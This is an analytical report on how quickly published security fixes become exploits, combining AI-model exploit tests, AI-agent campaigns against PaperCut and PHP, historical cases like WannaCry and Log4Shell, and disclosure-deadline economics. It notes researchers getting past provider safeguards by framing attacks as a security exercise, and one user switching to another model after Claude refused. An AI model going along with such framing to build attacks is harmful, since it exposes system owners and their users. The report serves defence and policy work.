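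The time from a patch's release to the first attack doesn't account for later attackers. Help Net Security describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server that at least two groups exploited before the patches were released and three more exploited afterward. The time to the first attack is therefore negative, even though more than half of the known groups began exploiting the flaw when a fix was already available.

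Recent averages may also be too low. If analysts group flaws by the year of the patch, a flaw patched in December and first exploited the following summer is missing when that year's average is first calculated. Flaws that are never exploited have no interval between patch and attack, so the average excludes them.

### How fast can a model do it?

A controlled test avoids these problems because the researchers know exactly when the attacker saw the fix. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. The models also received patches for 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. The models had no internet access.

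The models first had to make the unpatched program crash in a way that the patched one did not, which shows that they had located the right flaw. Then they had to turn the crash into a working exploit. For Firefox, that meant reading a secret file that the engine should not be able to reach, and for Windows, going from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, got these results:

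| | Firefox engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 18 | 21 |
| Crashes | 14 | 18 |
| Time to first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to last crash | About 3 hours | Under 6 hours |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time to last exploit | About 12 hours | 5.7 hours |
| Cost of exploits | Not given | $15,700, or about $2,000 each |

(The 5.7 hours come from Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.)

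Anthropic's publicly available models were much better at causing crashes than at producing exploits. With its safeguards switched off, Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the Firefox engine with 11 of the 18 flaws but produced only two exploits there and none on Windows. Counting only crashes would therefore have made it look much closer to Mythos Preview than it was.

Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the Firefox flaws within about 12 hours. In Lohn and Jackson's historical data, the share of flaws with an exploit takes about a month to reach 44%. The comparison is rough because their data cover all kinds of software and depend on somebody wanting to write an exploit, whereas the model was told to try every flaw.

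The exploits would have been ready before users had the fixes. The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour and was finished 18 days before Mozilla's release with the fix. All eight Windows exploits would have been ready before Microsoft's Autopatch service delivered the update to any enrolled device.

These exploits are not equivalent to real attacks. The Firefox tests used the engine alone, without the browser's other protections. The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. The times are also the fastest of several attempts at each flaw, so an attacker would have to run many attempts side by side to match them. Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, but their model failed on 13 of the 21 Windows flaws.

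### Can an open-weight model attack a whole browser?

Four months later, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested the complete Firefox browser, using the open-weight model GLM-5.3. They gave the model only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

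GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each, and the fastest attack took 12. They described the task to the model as a security exercise, and no safeguards from Z.ai or any other provider stopped them.

The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the spending. The Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total, including early experiments and a realistic offline environment for the model to work in. That is at least about $17,000 for each of the six releases. A criminal starting from nothing might also have to spend a lot before the first success, but could then reuse the setup for every later release or sell it.

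Published fixes were also not enough on their own to attack the most recent versions. Every attack on those versions combined a flaw from an upcoming fix with a zero-day, a flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed the zero-day in Firefox 159 on October 27, after Epoch AI reported it, which should make such attacks harder. For those versions at least, the experiment therefore measures how fast a model can turn a published fix into an attack when it also has a zero-day.

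GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome, although the researchers spent around another $100,000 on the attempt, so the Firefox result doesn't carry over to every browser. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available when they wrote.

Both browsers now release updates every week, which is still slow compared with these times. Suppose Mozilla publishes fixes at random times during the week and ships each one in the next release. An attacker who needs 12 hours to build an exploit would have it ready before the release for 93% of fixes, and one who needs 48 hours for 71%. With daily releases, the 12-hour attacker would still beat the release for half of the fixes, but the 48-hour attacker never would. Users would still need time to install each release.

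Mozilla could avoid that part of the gap by keeping fixes out of its public code until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend. Attackers would then not see a fix before users could get it.

### PaperCut: from an empty folder to 440 break-ins

On August 31, 2026, a criminal used the same approach against PaperCut's print-management software. GreyNoise, a security company that had been watching the attacker's server since July, reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute.

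PaperCut published a warning on August 27. At 14:44 UTC on August 31, the attacker created a workspace and downloaded the warning, along with patched and unpatched versions of the program. The attacker also looked for exploits that others had published. By 18:39 the attacker had broken into a real server in Australia, and by 21:00 had full control of the victim's network.

The main campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of AI agents, running a DeepSeek model through OpenAI's Codex software, broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of September 2 they had reached at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organizations. Almost half of the installations belonged to schools and other educational institutions, probably because they are PaperCut's main customers.

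Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files recovered from the same server, and they too show the attacker comparing patched and unpatched versions on August 31. This is good evidence that the fix helped the attacker. It doesn't show how long the attack would have taken without the fix, since the attacker was also searching for other people's exploits.

Beazley Security's *Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in PaperCut NG/MF Under Active Exploitation* (2026) dates the first exploitation, by other attackers, to August 26. The first known attack therefore came one day before PaperCut's warning, and the AI campaign began four days after it. A table of average times to exploit would probably include only the first attack, as minus one day, although the AI campaign is the one known to have hit hundreds of organizations.

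Four days was very little time to patch. If the number of unpatched systems halves every three weeks, 12% have the fix after four days. If halving takes 100 days, under 3% do. Some owners who patched quickly may still have been vulnerable, because watchTowr, another security company, found a way around the first emergency patch and PaperCut had to issue a second. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *PaperCut security advisory (AV26-858)* (2026) lists every version before the second patch as vulnerable. GreyNoise does not report how many victims had installed the first patch.

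The agents collected passwords or other credentials from 280 of the 440 installations but gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations. Gaining control took between 5 and 144 minutes. In some cases the attacker left a compromised server alone for days before continuing, which suggests that there were more break-ins than one person could follow up. At least one attack failed because a web filter in front of the server blocked it.

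### PHP2Shell: a leak, a rush and limited damage

With the PHP flaws of October 2026, by contrast, details seem to have leaked before the fix. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects statements from companies that were watching for attacks. The October 17 attempt was on one of Amazon's decoy servers. Amazon saw more attempts on October 21, starting around 02:00 UTC, twelve hours before the fixes were due. These came through different anonymizing services and varied in content, so Amazon thinks several attackers were involved. It does not know how the first attacker learned of the flaws, or whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real server.

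OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a smaller set of decoys, which received the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. Only nine internet addresses made such requests in 48 hours. These decoys could not be broken into, so they too recorded only attempts.

Many owners acted before they found out. Some websites went into maintenance mode, and Constantin reports that Japanese banks went offline. Taking a server offline ends its exposure immediately, but customers lose the service. The hosting company DreamHost had updated its entire network by October 22, but most of the internet updated much more slowly.

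The first known successful attacks came two or three days after the fix. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that GreyNoise had seen at least six by October 29. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that attackers reached password data at a European government body and left signs that they had used AI agents.

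The security company Dream uncovered the largest known campaign. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) attributes it to an apparently Chinese attacker who had some AI tools. Greig counts 24 firewalls as victims and reports that the attacker first found about 19,000 firewalls of the right kind on the internet. The attacker narrowed these to 240 by keeping only certain versions in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, then got into a tenth of them, mostly on October 23 and 24. The exploit was made for that kind of firewall and needed a further flaw to take full control.

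PHP2Shell's time to exploit is therefore minus four days if attempts count, or two to three days if only known successes count. It is weaker evidence than PaperCut for the effect of publishing a fix. Dream thinks the attacker developed the exploit independently of the others in circulation, but it is unclear whether the work started from the fix, the leak or an earlier discovery.

Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. The damage known so far is small for software that runs most websites. Whittaker attributed this partly to the flaws being hard to exploit, and other findings support that. Tsai quotes the security company Wiz, which had found no public exploit that worked against an arbitrary target, although some of its partners had private exploits that worked against a variety of targets. Tsai also quotes a computer scientist's explanation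 that the attack works on quiet test machines but is easily disrupted on busy servers.

That was hard to know on October 21, and the count of victims may still grow. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attacker only left a way to return later. Dream learned of them by finding the attacker's files, and other victims may not know they were breached. Patched servers may also need more work, because *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another PHP flaw on November 23 that reopens the attack route.

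### Most flaws never lead to an attack

Attackers exploit very few published flaws, and Qualys put the share at 0.74% for 2025. This suggests that a model's ability to exploit a flaw in an afternoon is weak evidence that anyone will exploit it in a real attack.

Attackers ignore some flaws partly because exploits are expensive to write, but that cost is falling. A flaw that would earn a criminal $10,000 is not worth $20,000 of an expert's time, but it may be worth $2,000 of computing. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of the 14, and gained full control with at least one of those rated unlikely. The ratings could still be right, because they are predictions of what attackers will do, and the model was given its targets. But any rating that depends on an exploit being hard to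 write will need revision.

Even when exploits are cheap, an attacker still has to find vulnerable targets, reach them, avoid notice and make money from the access. The PaperCut attacker had hundreds of agents but full control of only 12 networks. The firewall attacker seems to have cared about only one organization on the list. In both campaigns, getting in was easier than using the access, so halving the price of an exploit again might not have led to serious harm to many more victims.

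If exploits become easier to build, defenders' work could change a great deal even if most flaws are never exploited. If the exploited share tripled, almost 98% of flaws would still never lead to an attack, but the number that did would rise from about one a day to three. Defenders would also have to identify those flaws within hours of the fix instead of weeks.

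## Why did WannaCry, NotPetya and Log4Shell do damage although fixes existed?

People often cite WannaCry, NotPetya and Log4Shell, which all happened before AI models could write exploits, as evidence of the damage slow patching does. WannaCry and NotPetya were programs that spread between Windows computers in 2017 and made the computers' files unusable. Log4Shell was a flaw, made public in December 2021, in a small component that thousands of other programs contain. Owners' failure to install an existing fix is close to the whole explanation only for WannaCry.

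### The leak of a state-built exploit

WannaCry and NotPetya both used a flaw in Windows file and printer sharing. Sramek, Jursa and Rypacek write in *Avast Wi-Fi Inspector can tell you if your PC is vulnerable* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) probably discovered the flaw, kept it secret and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) confirms that the exploits behind WannaCry were stolen from the NSA. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month after Microsoft released a patch.

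| Date | Days after patch | Event | Still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2017 | 0 | Microsoft releases the patch | Not known |
| April 14, 2017 | 31 | Shadow Brokers publish the exploit | Not known |
| May 12, 2017 | 59 | WannaCry | 55% of Windows 7 computers |
| June 27, 2017 | 105 | NotPetya | Not known |
| May 2018 | About 14 months | A year after WannaCry | 29% of Windows computers |

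Before April 14, only the NSA and whoever had stolen the exploit were known to have it. Afterward, anyone could download it. The number of possible attackers jumped in a day, as it can when a developer releases an open-weight model, instead of following an S-curve. Defenders had no lead time against the NSA, which had the exploit before a patch existed. They had at least 31 days against criminals who needed a ready-made exploit. Microsoft found that WannaCry's makers had used the public exploit code.

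The antivirus company Avast infers from the dates that someone warned Microsoft about the theft. If so, the warning gave owners a month they would not otherwise have had.

### Why did the patch not protect the health service?

WannaCry infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries within a day, according to a Europol figure in Smart (2018), *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack*. SecurityWeek's *One Year After WannaCry Outbreak, EternalBlue Exploit Still a Threat* gives an estimate of nearly half a million devices in ten days. Renault stopped production at several factories. As with the Code Red worm, the outcome depended on how many machines had been patched when the attack began.

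The best-documented victim is the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The official inquiry, the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the organizations that run hospitals, ambulances and community services. WannaCry locked devices at 34 trusts and 595 general practices. Another 46 disrupted trusts had not reported infections, but many had shut down their systems as a precaution or depended on data from an infected trust.

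NHS England counted 6,912 appointments canceled because of WannaCry and estimated the total at about 19,500. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere, though no NHS organization reported harm to a patient. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) puts the cost at roughly £92 million, including £73 million for IT work, but notes that the estimate rests on little data. Victims worldwide had paid the criminals only about $99,000 when iTnews' *Windows 7 machines most impacted by WannaCrypt* appeared.

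Infections in a small share of machines can cause widespread disruption. NHS England found infections in only 1% of the NHS's diagnostic equipment, such as scanners, yet a third of trusts had disruption. Some of the disruption occurred because hospitals disconnected equipment to protect it.

On March 17 and again in late April, NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, asked trusts to install the patch. Smart, then chief information officer for health and social care in England, reports that none of the 80 affected organizations had done so. (Smart dates the second request to April 25, and the National Audit Office dates it to April 28.)

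That finding counts only victims, so it doesn't give the coverage across the NHS, which nobody knew. The National Audit Office found that the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had acted on an alert, and that NHS Digital could advise trusts but not give them orders. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

The failure was therefore in installing the patch, and no central body could notice it. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which had a patch. Early reports blamed Windows XP, an old version for which Microsoft no longer issued regular patches, but only about 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran it. The same was true elsewhere. The Express Tribune reports that Windows 7 accounted for 67% of 160,000 infected computers, and that in laboratory tests XP machines crashed before they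 could pass the infection on. Hospitals could not patch some scanners themselves, because the scanners had XP built in and only the manufacturer could update them.

NHS Digital told the inquiry that better firewall management would also have protected trusts, whether or not they had patched.

Of the 34 NHS trusts that WannaCry infected, 23 employed more staff than the median trust. That fits the model in which one vulnerable machine is enough to infect a trust, since a larger network is more likely to contain one. Of the 34, 29 were in two NHS regions, and NHS England thinks this is because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day.

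Patching was much faster once the attack began. By the evening of Sunday, May 14, 44% of general practices had the necessary patches. Smart reports that IT teams had rebuilt and patched 95% of the infected practices by May 17. That corresponds to a half-life of little more than a day. Staff worked through the weekend and put other tasks aside, which no organization could do for every patch. But the speed suggests that patching was slow in the eight weeks before the attack more because of priorities and staffing than because of any technical limit.

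### How one domain name stopped most of the spread

British researcher Marcus Hutchins cut the WannaCry attack short by registering a web domain, as he described under the pen name MalwareTech in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). Before locking any files, WannaCry tried to contact that domain, which had been unregistered, and shut itself down if it got an answer.

After getting home at about 2:30 p.m. on May 12, Hutchins obtained a copy of the program, noticed the domain and registered it. Hutchins had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year, mainly to count infected machines and warn their owners, and did not know that this one would stop the program. A colleague at first concluded that registering it had caused the program to lock everyone's files. Hutchins did not confirm that a response from the domain stopped the program until rerunning it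 with and without the domain after about 6:30 p.m.

The campaign had started at about 9 a.m. British time, so the worm spread freely for between five and a half and nine and a half hours. The domain is usually called a kill switch, but Hutchins doubts that the criminals meant it as one. Some systems for studying malicious programs answer every request, even for domains that do not exist. WannaCry would have treated an answer as a sign that it was running on such a system, and shut down to hide its behavior.

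In the model's terms, registering the domain stopped the attack without reducing the number of unpatched machines. It protected machines in every country at once, and no owner had to install anything. It did not recover files already locked, and it worked only where the program could reach the domain, so Microsoft had to warn administrators not to block it, although blocking a malicious program's domain is normally sensible. The criminals could still remove the check and try again.

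Defenders can't rely on a mistake like this, and the patch was still necessary afterward. Avast blocked 54 million WannaCry attacks in March 2018 alone, according to its article *I still WannaCry one year later* (2018).

### NotPetya could reach patched machines

When NotPetya struck on June 27, 2017, the patch was 105 days old, and WannaCry had already given owners a good reason to install it. NotPetya still did more than $10 billion of damage, according to a White House assessment, and cost the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million.

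The NotPetya attackers tampered with an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes, so customers received the malware in an update they had reason to trust. *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022) notes that NotPetya spread within networks partly through EternalBlue. It also collected login details from infected computers and used them to enter others. Microsoft's patch did not prevent this second method, because a fully patched computer still accepts a valid administrator's password.

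It is too strong to claim that faster patching would have prevented NotPetya, because it also spread through stolen passwords. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected computer would infect three others through the flaw and two through stolen passwords. If the share of unpatched computers halved every 30 days, 91% of computers would be patched by day 105. Each infected computer would then infect only 0.27 others through the flaw, but still two through passwords, so the outbreak would keep growing at 2.27 new infections for each existing one. Patching every computer would only reduce that total to two.

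Faster patching would have helped most against NotPetya in networks where a stolen password gave access to only a few machines, because there the malware spread mainly through the unpatched flaw. Other networks needed different defenses, such as administrator accounts that work on only part of the network. The first failure was at M.E.Doc's maker, which lost control of its own software updates. Anyone who relies on automatic updates to patch quickly also depends heavily on each supplier's security.

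### Log4Shell: exploitation before the release

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. A volunteer team maintains it under the Apache Software Foundation. In 2013 the team accepted a feature that, under some conditions, let an outsider run commands on a machine running Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, established the order of events.

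| Date | Days from official release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 24, 2021 | −16 | An engineer at Alibaba reports the flaw privately |
| November 29 | −11 | Work on the fix becomes publicly visible |
| December 1 | −9 | Earliest known exploitation |
| December 5 | −5 | Developers add the fix to the public source code |
| December 9 | −1 | A post on the Chinese network WeChat reveals the flaw |
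| December 10 | 0 | Apache releases the fixed version |

The December 1 activity may not have been an attack. The company that saw it thought someone was testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found no other use of the flaw before December 9. Less than two hours after the WeChat post, one company saw a surge of scanning. Five days later Cloudflare was recording 400 attempts a second, though many came from researchers looking for vulnerable systems.

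An owner who installed every release immediately would still have been open to attack for about a day, so it is misleading to say that a fix existed and owners ignored it. The patch gap had opened several days before the release. The board thinks it reasonable to suspect that the WeChat post's author worked out the flaw from a December 6 test version, but could not confirm this.

Researchers soon found more flaws in Log4j after the first fix, and Apache issued further versions on December 14, 18 and 28. System owners who wanted each fix as it came out had to update four times in under three weeks.

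### Why a buried component takes so long to replace

Most owners had never chosen to install Log4j. A developer had built it into a product, and often another company had built that product into a larger one. Apache had no list of customers to notify, and common scanning tools often missed a component buried that deeply. A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, would in principle solve this, but none of the representatives the Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with from organizations that use such lists reported having used them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j.

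Delays add up when a fix must pass through several suppliers, as with firewalls that contain their own copy of PHP. If two suppliers and then the owner must act, and each step has a half-life of 30 days, 66% of systems remain unpatched after 90 days, compared with 12.5% for a single step. Many owners used temporary measures in the meantime, such as filtering suspicious traffic or disconnecting affected systems.

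In July 2022 the board found that many organizations had still not finished patching, and it expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Tenable reported later that year that 2.5% of the systems in its data were vulnerable in October, down from about 10% the previous December, which is a half-life of roughly five months. But 72% of organizations had at least one vulnerable system. If vulnerable systems were spread at random, an organization would need only about 50 systems to have a 72% chance of containing one. Most of Tenable's customers probably have many more systems than that, so the vulnerable ones must have been concentrated in some organizations. Tenable also found that 29% of vulnerable systems had become vulnerable again after a complete repair.

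Attacks using Log4Shell seem to have done less damage than experts expected. The Cyber Safety Review Board learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, although criminals used the flaw for ransomware and states used it too. The board cautions that victims rarely have to report break-ins and that nobody keeps a central count. One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw, about as much as 16 people work in a year. Such efforts delayed other work, including fixing other flaws, as the queue models would predict.

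### How well does the basic model fit?

The simple formula, with no floor and the patch ready on day 0, makes these predictions for the two Windows attacks:

| Attack | Days after patch | Unpatched, 100-day half-life | Unpatched, 30-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 59 | 66% | 26% |
| NotPetya | 105 | 48% | 9% |

Measurements from the days around WannaCry are both above and below these figures. Sramek and colleagues scanned computers from May 8 to 18 and found the flaw on 55% of those running Windows 7, 22% running Windows 8 and 4% running Windows 10. If every computer was vulnerable on March 14, the half-life varied by version, from about 70 days for Windows 7 to 27 for Windows 8 and 13 for Windows 10.

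However, the starting share may have been lower than 100%. On Windows XP, which had no public patch until the attack, the scans found the flaw on only 74% of computers. Some of the others had presumably switched off file sharing, and a few may have received Microsoft's emergency patch. If Windows 7, the version that suffered most, also started at 74%, the flaw's half-life on it was nearly 140 days, so the 100-day figure is plausible for that version. According to iTnews, Verizon similarly found that half of organizations take at least three months to install major patches.

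WannaCry's exploit did not work on Windows 10, patched or not, so the share of computers without the patch overstates the share that the attack could reach.

The model fits less well over a longer period. A half-life of 100 days would leave about 5% of computers unpatched after 14 months, but Avast found 29% still vulnerable. Tech Monitor quotes figures from the same data that range from 10% in the United States to 40% in Russia. Other patching records have the same long tail of unpatched machines. Kopriva still found 5,565 vulnerable machines directly on the internet in July 2022.

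For NotPetya, the formula might describe how many machines were open to EternalBlue, but it is little help in estimating how many NotPetya could reach, because stolen passwords worked on patched machines too. For Log4Shell, it correctly implies that almost every affected system was unprotected when the attacks began, since the fix was released a day later. If exposure were all that mattered, the formula would have predicted severe damage, but the board found much less.

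Two of the three cases involve the same flaw, so they are not three independent tests of the model. All three are also famous because they caused harm or seemed about to. Flaws that owners patched in time, or patched late without consequences, don't get official inquiries. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often a late patch leads to serious damage. Researchers would have to choose flaws before knowing the outcomes, then record how quickly owners patched and how much harm followed.

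## Does keeping a flaw secret buy enough time to fix it?

Coordinated disclosure is meant to keep a flaw secret until there is a fix. The Log4j developers lost their head start when a post on WeChat revealed the flaw the day before their release.

The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's developer, usually with a demonstration and a date for making the details public. The developer confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a fix. If other companies' products have the same flaw, everyone involved agrees on an embargo, because the first company to release a fix would expose the others' customers. On the agreed day, the developers release their fixes with a public warning, and owners start installing the fixes. The finder publishes the technical details then or some weeks later.

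An embargo can cover the preparation delay in the earlier formula, but usually not the time needed to install the fix. PHP's maintainers partly avoided this problem by giving large hosting companies the fix early, though the details seem to have leaked.

### Where the 90 days came from

People who found software flaws used to let developers set the timetable for fixing them. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that Google's researchers did this for over a decade. It says many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Finders responded by setting deadlines. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120 days, and Yahoo allowed 90. Google (2015) extended Project Zero's 90-day limit to the rest of the company.

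From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a rule known as "90+30." Developers had 90 days to release a fix, and the team published the flaw's details 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install it. If there was no fix by day 90, the team published the details then, unless the developer promised a fix within another 14 days. Developers had only seven days to fix flaws that were already under attack.

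Developers nearly always met these deadlines. Of 1,927 flaws reported under the rules with a grace period, they fixed 85% within 90 days and another 12% in the next 14 days. The team published only 60 without a fix. It also found that, over seven years, one company became 40% faster at responding to reports about the same product. The team had no comparison group, so some of that improvement might have happened without the deadlines.

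In July 2025 the team began announcing flaws much earlier, within about a week of reporting them. The announcements include the developer, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that companies often build other firms' components into their products and are slow to adopt fixes for them, so early notice helps them prepare. Willis did not expect the announcements to materially help attackers, since everybody knows that complex software has flaws.

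### Why an intermediate deadline can be best

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treat the disclosure deadline as a problem of incentives. A coordinator acting in the public interest chooses when to publish the flaw, and the developer then chooses when to release a patch, weighing the cost of hurrying against its own share of the damage. Because users bear the rest of the damage, a developer with no deadline patches too late. Immediate publication makes the developer hurry but exposes users to every attacker until the patch is ready. The best deadline usually falls between immediate publication and indefinite secrecy.

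A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a patch that takes τ days costs the developer $8.1 million/τ, so a 90-day patch costs $90,000 and a 45-day patch costs $180,000. While the flaw is secret, attacks cost users $1,000 a day, because a few attackers may have found it. After publication, attacks cost users $36,000 a day until the patch is ready. The developer bears a ninth of these losses, and every user installs the patch immediately.

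On day τ, waiting one more day to release the patch saves the developer about $8.1 million/τ². While the flaw is secret, that day also costs the developer $111, so without a deadline it would wait until day 270, when the cost equals the saving. If all of the users' losses were counted, the best day would be day 90. Once the flaw is public, each day costs the developer $4,000, which would lead it to finish on day 45. If the deadline for publishing the flaw falls between day 45 and day 270, the developer therefore releases the patch exactly on the deadline.

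The last column of the table shows what happens if more attackers find the flaw on their own, so that attacks during the secret period cost $9,000 a day.

| Details published | Total cost, rediscovery rare | Total cost, rediscovery common |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $1,800,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Day 30 | $750,000 | $990,000 |
| Day 45 | $225,000 | $585,000 |
| Day 90 | $180,000 | $900,000 |
| Only with the patch | $300,000 | $900,000 |

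The best of these deadlines is 90 days when rediscovery is rare and 45 days when it is common. With common rediscovery, 30 days is worse than 90, because the developer still needs 45 days and the flaw is public for the last 15. More rediscovery therefore justifies shortening a deadline, but not below the time developers need to fix the flaw.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions for disclosure deadlines to work. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the developer must finish the patch before someone else finds the flaw, and turning the patch into an exploit must take long enough for owners to install the patch first. The third condition already fails for some flaws, because AI models have turned published fixes into exploits within hours.

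*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models users who can ignore an update. In that model, releasing an update can be the best policy only if a hacker can find zero-days easily. If zero-days are hard to find, the update may reveal a flaw that nobody would otherwise have attacked, leaving users who don't install it worse off. By that reasoning, AI that makes flaws easier to find strengthens the case for publishing fixes.

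### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The two best-known estimates, both from 2017, differ widely. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the think tank RAND, tracked a private collection of zero-days. CyberScoop reports that others had found and published 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

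*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper put the overall rate at 15–20% within a year, and Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* gives a figure from that version of 19% within 90 days for Android. A flaw kept secret for 90 days would be rediscovered in about one case in 115 at RAND's rate, and in almost one in five at the 19% Android rate.

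Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Ablon counted a collision only when someone else found the same flaw and disclosed it, which excluded finders who kept quiet. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to developers, where a second report shows up as a duplicate. Many researchers search Chrome and Android at the same time, often for rewards, whereas RAND's collection contained flaws that its owners had managed to keep private. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also warns that the RAND dataset was small and possibly unusual.

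Neither team could count attackers who found a flaw and told no one, though an embargo has to get a fix out before those attackers use the flaw. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026), a post about failed embargoes on the blog *Rants of a deranged squirrel*, makes the same point about a 2009 Windows flaw. At least six parties discovered that flaw independently, counting only those who came forward.

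Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened in the first month after the original disclosure. If that holds for flaws under embargo, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would prevent fewer than 40% of rediscoveries.

All of this predates AI models that can find flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery has become more common as models have improved, but gives no rate. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten cheap models on flaws that AI had already found, giving each model the files that contained them. All ten models found the same 21 flaws, 18 of them in JavaScript or PHP, two languages common on websites. All ten missed another 11, nine of them in C, the language of most operating systems.

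*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) also used low-level C code, testing models on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. Given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Stronger models have come out since, but keeping a flaw secret probably now buys less time if it is in a website's code than if it is deep in an operating system.

### Spectre and Meltdown: a secret with many keepers

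A flaw's secrecy can end without anyone rediscovering it. Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in the design of computer processors that could let one program read another's data. Processor makers, operating system developers and cloud companies all had to work on fixes, and Project Zero kept its reports private for 216 days, until January 2018. The delay required an extension, one of only ten that Project Zero had granted in 2,103 cases.

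The embargo broke early. One vendor quietly put fixes into its public code, assuming nobody would recognize them. Several teams had also discovered Meltdown independently by then, so the participants could not fully control how many people knew.

Every additional participant in an embargo makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking, an embargo between two companies fails 4% of the time and one among twenty fails 33%. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties, both because of this risk and because it has seen sharing lead to slower patches and arbitrary decisions about whom to include. But excluding a company leaves its customers unprotected on publication day.

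Open-source projects have a further problem, since their code is public. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes how Linux developers often fix a flaw in the open without comment while telling a closed list of security engineers how serious it is. Developers tried this in May 2026 with a flaw called Dirty Frag, but someone with no inside information saw the change, understood it and published a working exploit on May 7, five days before the embargo was due to end.

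### Is a rumor enough?

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argued that attackers no longer even need to see the fix. Someone had used Anthropic's Claude Fable model to find a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml component for web servers, and had reported it privately. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) recounts that Claude refused to investigate the affected code, but the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed and found several related flaws. Madhavapeddy's AI agent wrote an exploit for a test server in under a minute.

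Madhavapeddy then posted the proposed fix publicly for other developers to review, which normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later, the logs of Madhavapeddy's website recorded probes for the same kind of flaw.

These two observations are separate, and the first is better evidence. It shows that a model can find a flaw when a user names the component and the kind of mistake, though that is a rather detailed rumor, and it came from an expert who knew the code. The second observation is of probes, which don't show that an attack succeeded. They may have come from someone watching for new fixes, as Madhavapeddy believes, but websites constantly receive automated probes for common kinds of flaw like this one. It would help to know how often similar probes had arrived in the preceding weeks.

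Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their published descriptions and one (7%) when it did not. Hints clearly help, though a published description contains more information than a rumor does.

The early notices from Project Zero contain much less information. An entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* from October 30, 2026, gives only "Apple" and "Image Frameworks." In the Mythos-linked test, even strong models missed most of the flaws when they had the exact file, which suggests that an entry like this is a weak hint. Researchers could measure the risk directly by giving models only the public entries and counting how many of the listed flaws the models find before the deadline.

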